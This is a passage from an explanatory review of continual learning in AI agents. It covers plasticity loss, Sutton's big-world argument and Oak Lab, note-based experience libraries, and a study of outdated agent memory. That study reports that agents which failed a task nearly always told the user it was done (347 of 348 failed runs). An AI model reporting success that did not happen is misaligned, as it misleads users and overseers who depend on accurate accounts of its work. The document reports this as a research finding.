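where $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and $P$ is the number of parameters, leaving out the embedding table. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, about 9 trillion. Both are extrapolations well beyond the models tested.

No single user could supply that much experience, since 1.8 trillion tokens would take about 490 years at 10 million a day. But pretraining tokens count too, so by this formula a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would be in decline before anyone used it. It is unclear how much this would matter in practice, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small.

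They mention continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but did not test it. Their measurements give some reason to doubt it would be enough. In a 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become dormant, which is the kind of damage the algorithm repairs. A 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, but its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle.

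Work on forgetting in language models is also at an early stage. *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a network that stored no old data, yet forgot much less than one trained by ordinary fine-tuning as it moved between kinds of text. However, it predicted text less accurately than modern Transformers, the standard design for language models. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces both forgetting and loss of plasticity to how an update for one token changes the model's other predictions. It also gives a measurement of the model's output layer for predicting when restoring that layer will help the model learn again.

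### The big world argument

Sutton and Khurram Javed use what they call the big world hypothesis to argue that an agent has to keep learning, however good its initial training was. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) says an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep updating an approximate one.

Suppose an agent can store only one number, its prediction of tonight's sleep score. The score is 0.6 for half the year and 0.8 for the other half. The best fixed prediction is 0.7, which is always wrong by 0.1. An agent that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new score is wrong by 0.2 just after a change, but by only about 0.011 on average. A larger agent could learn when the score changes and stop updating. According to the big world hypothesis, no agent is ever large enough to do this for everything. *The World Is Bigger!* supports this by treating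 the agent as part of its environment, which must then have more capacity than the agent. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) concludes that an agent must take in, keep and discard the right information.

The premise that the world is too big to memorise is hard to dispute, but it supports any kind of continual adaptation. It doesn't imply that an agent's weights have to change, or that the agent shouldn't start from human text. For example, a model with fixed weights also adapts when it looks up today's train times.

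In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton's view that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". The lab's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, which *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) compares to the power of a human brain. The lab says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

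Sutton's abstract for his NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture* outlines a design in which every component learns continually and the agent keeps creating new abstractions from its experience. Each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. In principle, this could let an agent protect a weight that an old skill depends on while changing others quickly.

These aims have not yet been achieved. The 2024 experiments support one part of the plan by showing that a network can keep learning through thousands of tasks. But those networks classified small images or controlled a simulated ant, which is far from running a trillion parameters on as much power as a light bulb or two.

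### Fixed weights and written lessons

Developers usually avoid both forgetting and loss of plasticity by freezing the weights before they release a model. The agent can still adapt if it writes down what it learns and reads its notes later. Silver and Sutton count this as learning. In a footnote, they define reinforcement learning as adapting behaviour through experience "by any means", including changes in context, which alter the model's input but not its weights.

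Shalev and colleagues list three advantages of learning this way. It avoids expensive training, it can work after only a few experiences, and people can read what the agent has learned. They tested it on tasks that the agent met only once. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model attempted three or five tasks, and a second copy read the record of those attempts and rewrote the instructions for the next, different tasks. Training the second copy with GRPO made its instructions more useful on most kinds of task it had not trained on. This training still required repetition, because it scored each set of instructions by replaying the previous tasks.

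*Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system that keeps a scored library of past work. After each task, the system stores what the user seemed to want, a short script of how the agent did it, and a summary of the full record. When a similar request arrives, the system adds a few stored experiences to the model's input. It chooses them by how similar they are and how useful they have been, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

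On a benchmark, the test result can supply the reward. In ordinary use there is no such result, so another model reads the next few messages and infers how well the agent did on five aspects, such as the outcome and whether it understood the request. Each aspect gets −1, 0 or 1. The reward $r$ then updates the value $Q$ of every stored experience that the agent had used:

$$Q \leftarrow (1 - \alpha c)\,Q + \alpha c\, r$$

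Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $c$ is the judge's confidence. If an experience has a value of 0.4 and the reward is −1, then with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$ the value falls to 0.26. Higher confidence would lower it further. An experience's value therefore reflects how much it helped with later tasks, as far as that can be judged from a conversation.

Success rates rose considerably over repeated passes through each benchmark:

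| Benchmark | Model | Passes | First score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Qwen 3.5 397B | 15 | 63.0% | 82.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nex 1.1 | 12 | 60.8% | 83.0% |
| OpenRCA (diagnosing system faults) | Qwen 3.5 397B | 8 | 11.94% | 29.6% |

But every pass contained the same tasks, so the agent could look up its own earlier work on the same bug. The result is therefore weak evidence about learning in a stream, where the next task is new. Nie and colleagues also gave a library to a fresh agent, whose average score on the OneMillion Benchmark rose from 20.64 to 48.44. This shows that one agent's notes can help another, but the library came from earlier runs of the same benchmark, so this agent may also have gained from notes on the same tasks.

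### When remembered experience goes out of date

In a stream, what an agent has learned can also become outdated, a problem that repeated benchmark tasks cannot show. Suppose the guesthouse's software reads the day first, and the agent notes that 04/03/2027 worked for 4 March. If the owner then switches to software that reads the month first, following the note will lead the agent to book 3 April instead.

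In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change in November. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. The agent completed a task on one version, then a similar task on either the same version or the other one. In a third condition, it had no earlier task. The services gave no warning of a change. They accepted requests in the old form but ignored the part they did not recognise, so the agent could create an event with no participants and still see "accepted".

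Six models took part, and a program checked the stored records:

| Earlier experience | Documentation incomplete | Documentation complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| From the current version | 100% | 100% |
| From the other version | 23% | 26–49% |

When the documentation was incomplete, for example saying that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is highest, agents had to guess unless they had valid experience. Out-of-date experience was worse than none. When the documentation was complete, agents could have looked up the answer, but those with experience did so in at most 6% of runs. Many wrote `attendees` even when the tool definition they were given listed `guests`. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

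Agents succeeded less often on the changed service when they had done more earlier tasks. Their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Notes, memory files and saved scripts lowered the success rate less than a full conversation history did, but none of them avoided the drop.

Announcing that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling the agent to read the documentation raised success to 99% when Xu and colleagues put the instruction beside the request, but lowered it to 29% when they put it in the system prompt. When the documentation was incomplete, success was only 25% even with the instruction beside the request. The most reliable fix was to make the agent read back the stored result and correct any mistake. This raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but required more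 than twice the usual number of model calls.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the agent's own earlier task with a history they had written. When that history included a step that checked the result, success on the changed service was 88%, compared with 46% after the agent's own work. The agents copied the check, reading back the result in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after their own work. Without the checking step, success after the hand-written history was 58%. Tests of agent memory that rely on tidy, hand-written histories may therefore miss most of the problem. Recording how to check the work in an agent's memory could help, since the agent may copy that habit too.

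The services were artificial, the tasks were short and each change affected a single detail. Five of the six models often failed to check, but Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change and nearly always recovered, so the fault is not inevitable. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

### Notes compared with weight updates

| | Notes and stored experiences | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
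| Capacity | The store can grow, but only a few entries fit in the input | Can hold skills that are hard to put into words, but new ones may overwrite old ones |
| Cost | Cheap to write, with a small cost every time the model reads them | Expensive to train, with no extra reading afterwards |
| Transfer between users | Easy to copy, but may contain private details | One update can reach every user, but a personal one needs its own weights |
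| Inspection and reversal | People can read and delete a single entry | Developers can restore an earlier version, but lose everything learned since |

At two bytes per parameter, storing a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each of a million users would take 16 million gigabytes, while storing 100 kilobytes of notes for each would take 100 gigabytes. Training a small set of added weights for each user would reduce the difference, but the developer would still have to run and test a million training jobs.

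Notes are a poor substitute for practice when an agent lacks the skill. OpenWebRL's agent improved by 16 points through reinforcement learning on live websites, and it would be hard to write down everything that changed. A model also has to be capable enough to apply the notes it reads.

An agent can sensibly keep facts about a user or a service in notes, while its developer trains skills into the weights from many users' experience, as Cursor does every few hours. The agent can't tell from a note alone whether it is still true, so it also has to check its results. A model trained on the old calendar could make the same mistake as one using an old note, and its developer could not fix it by deleting a line.
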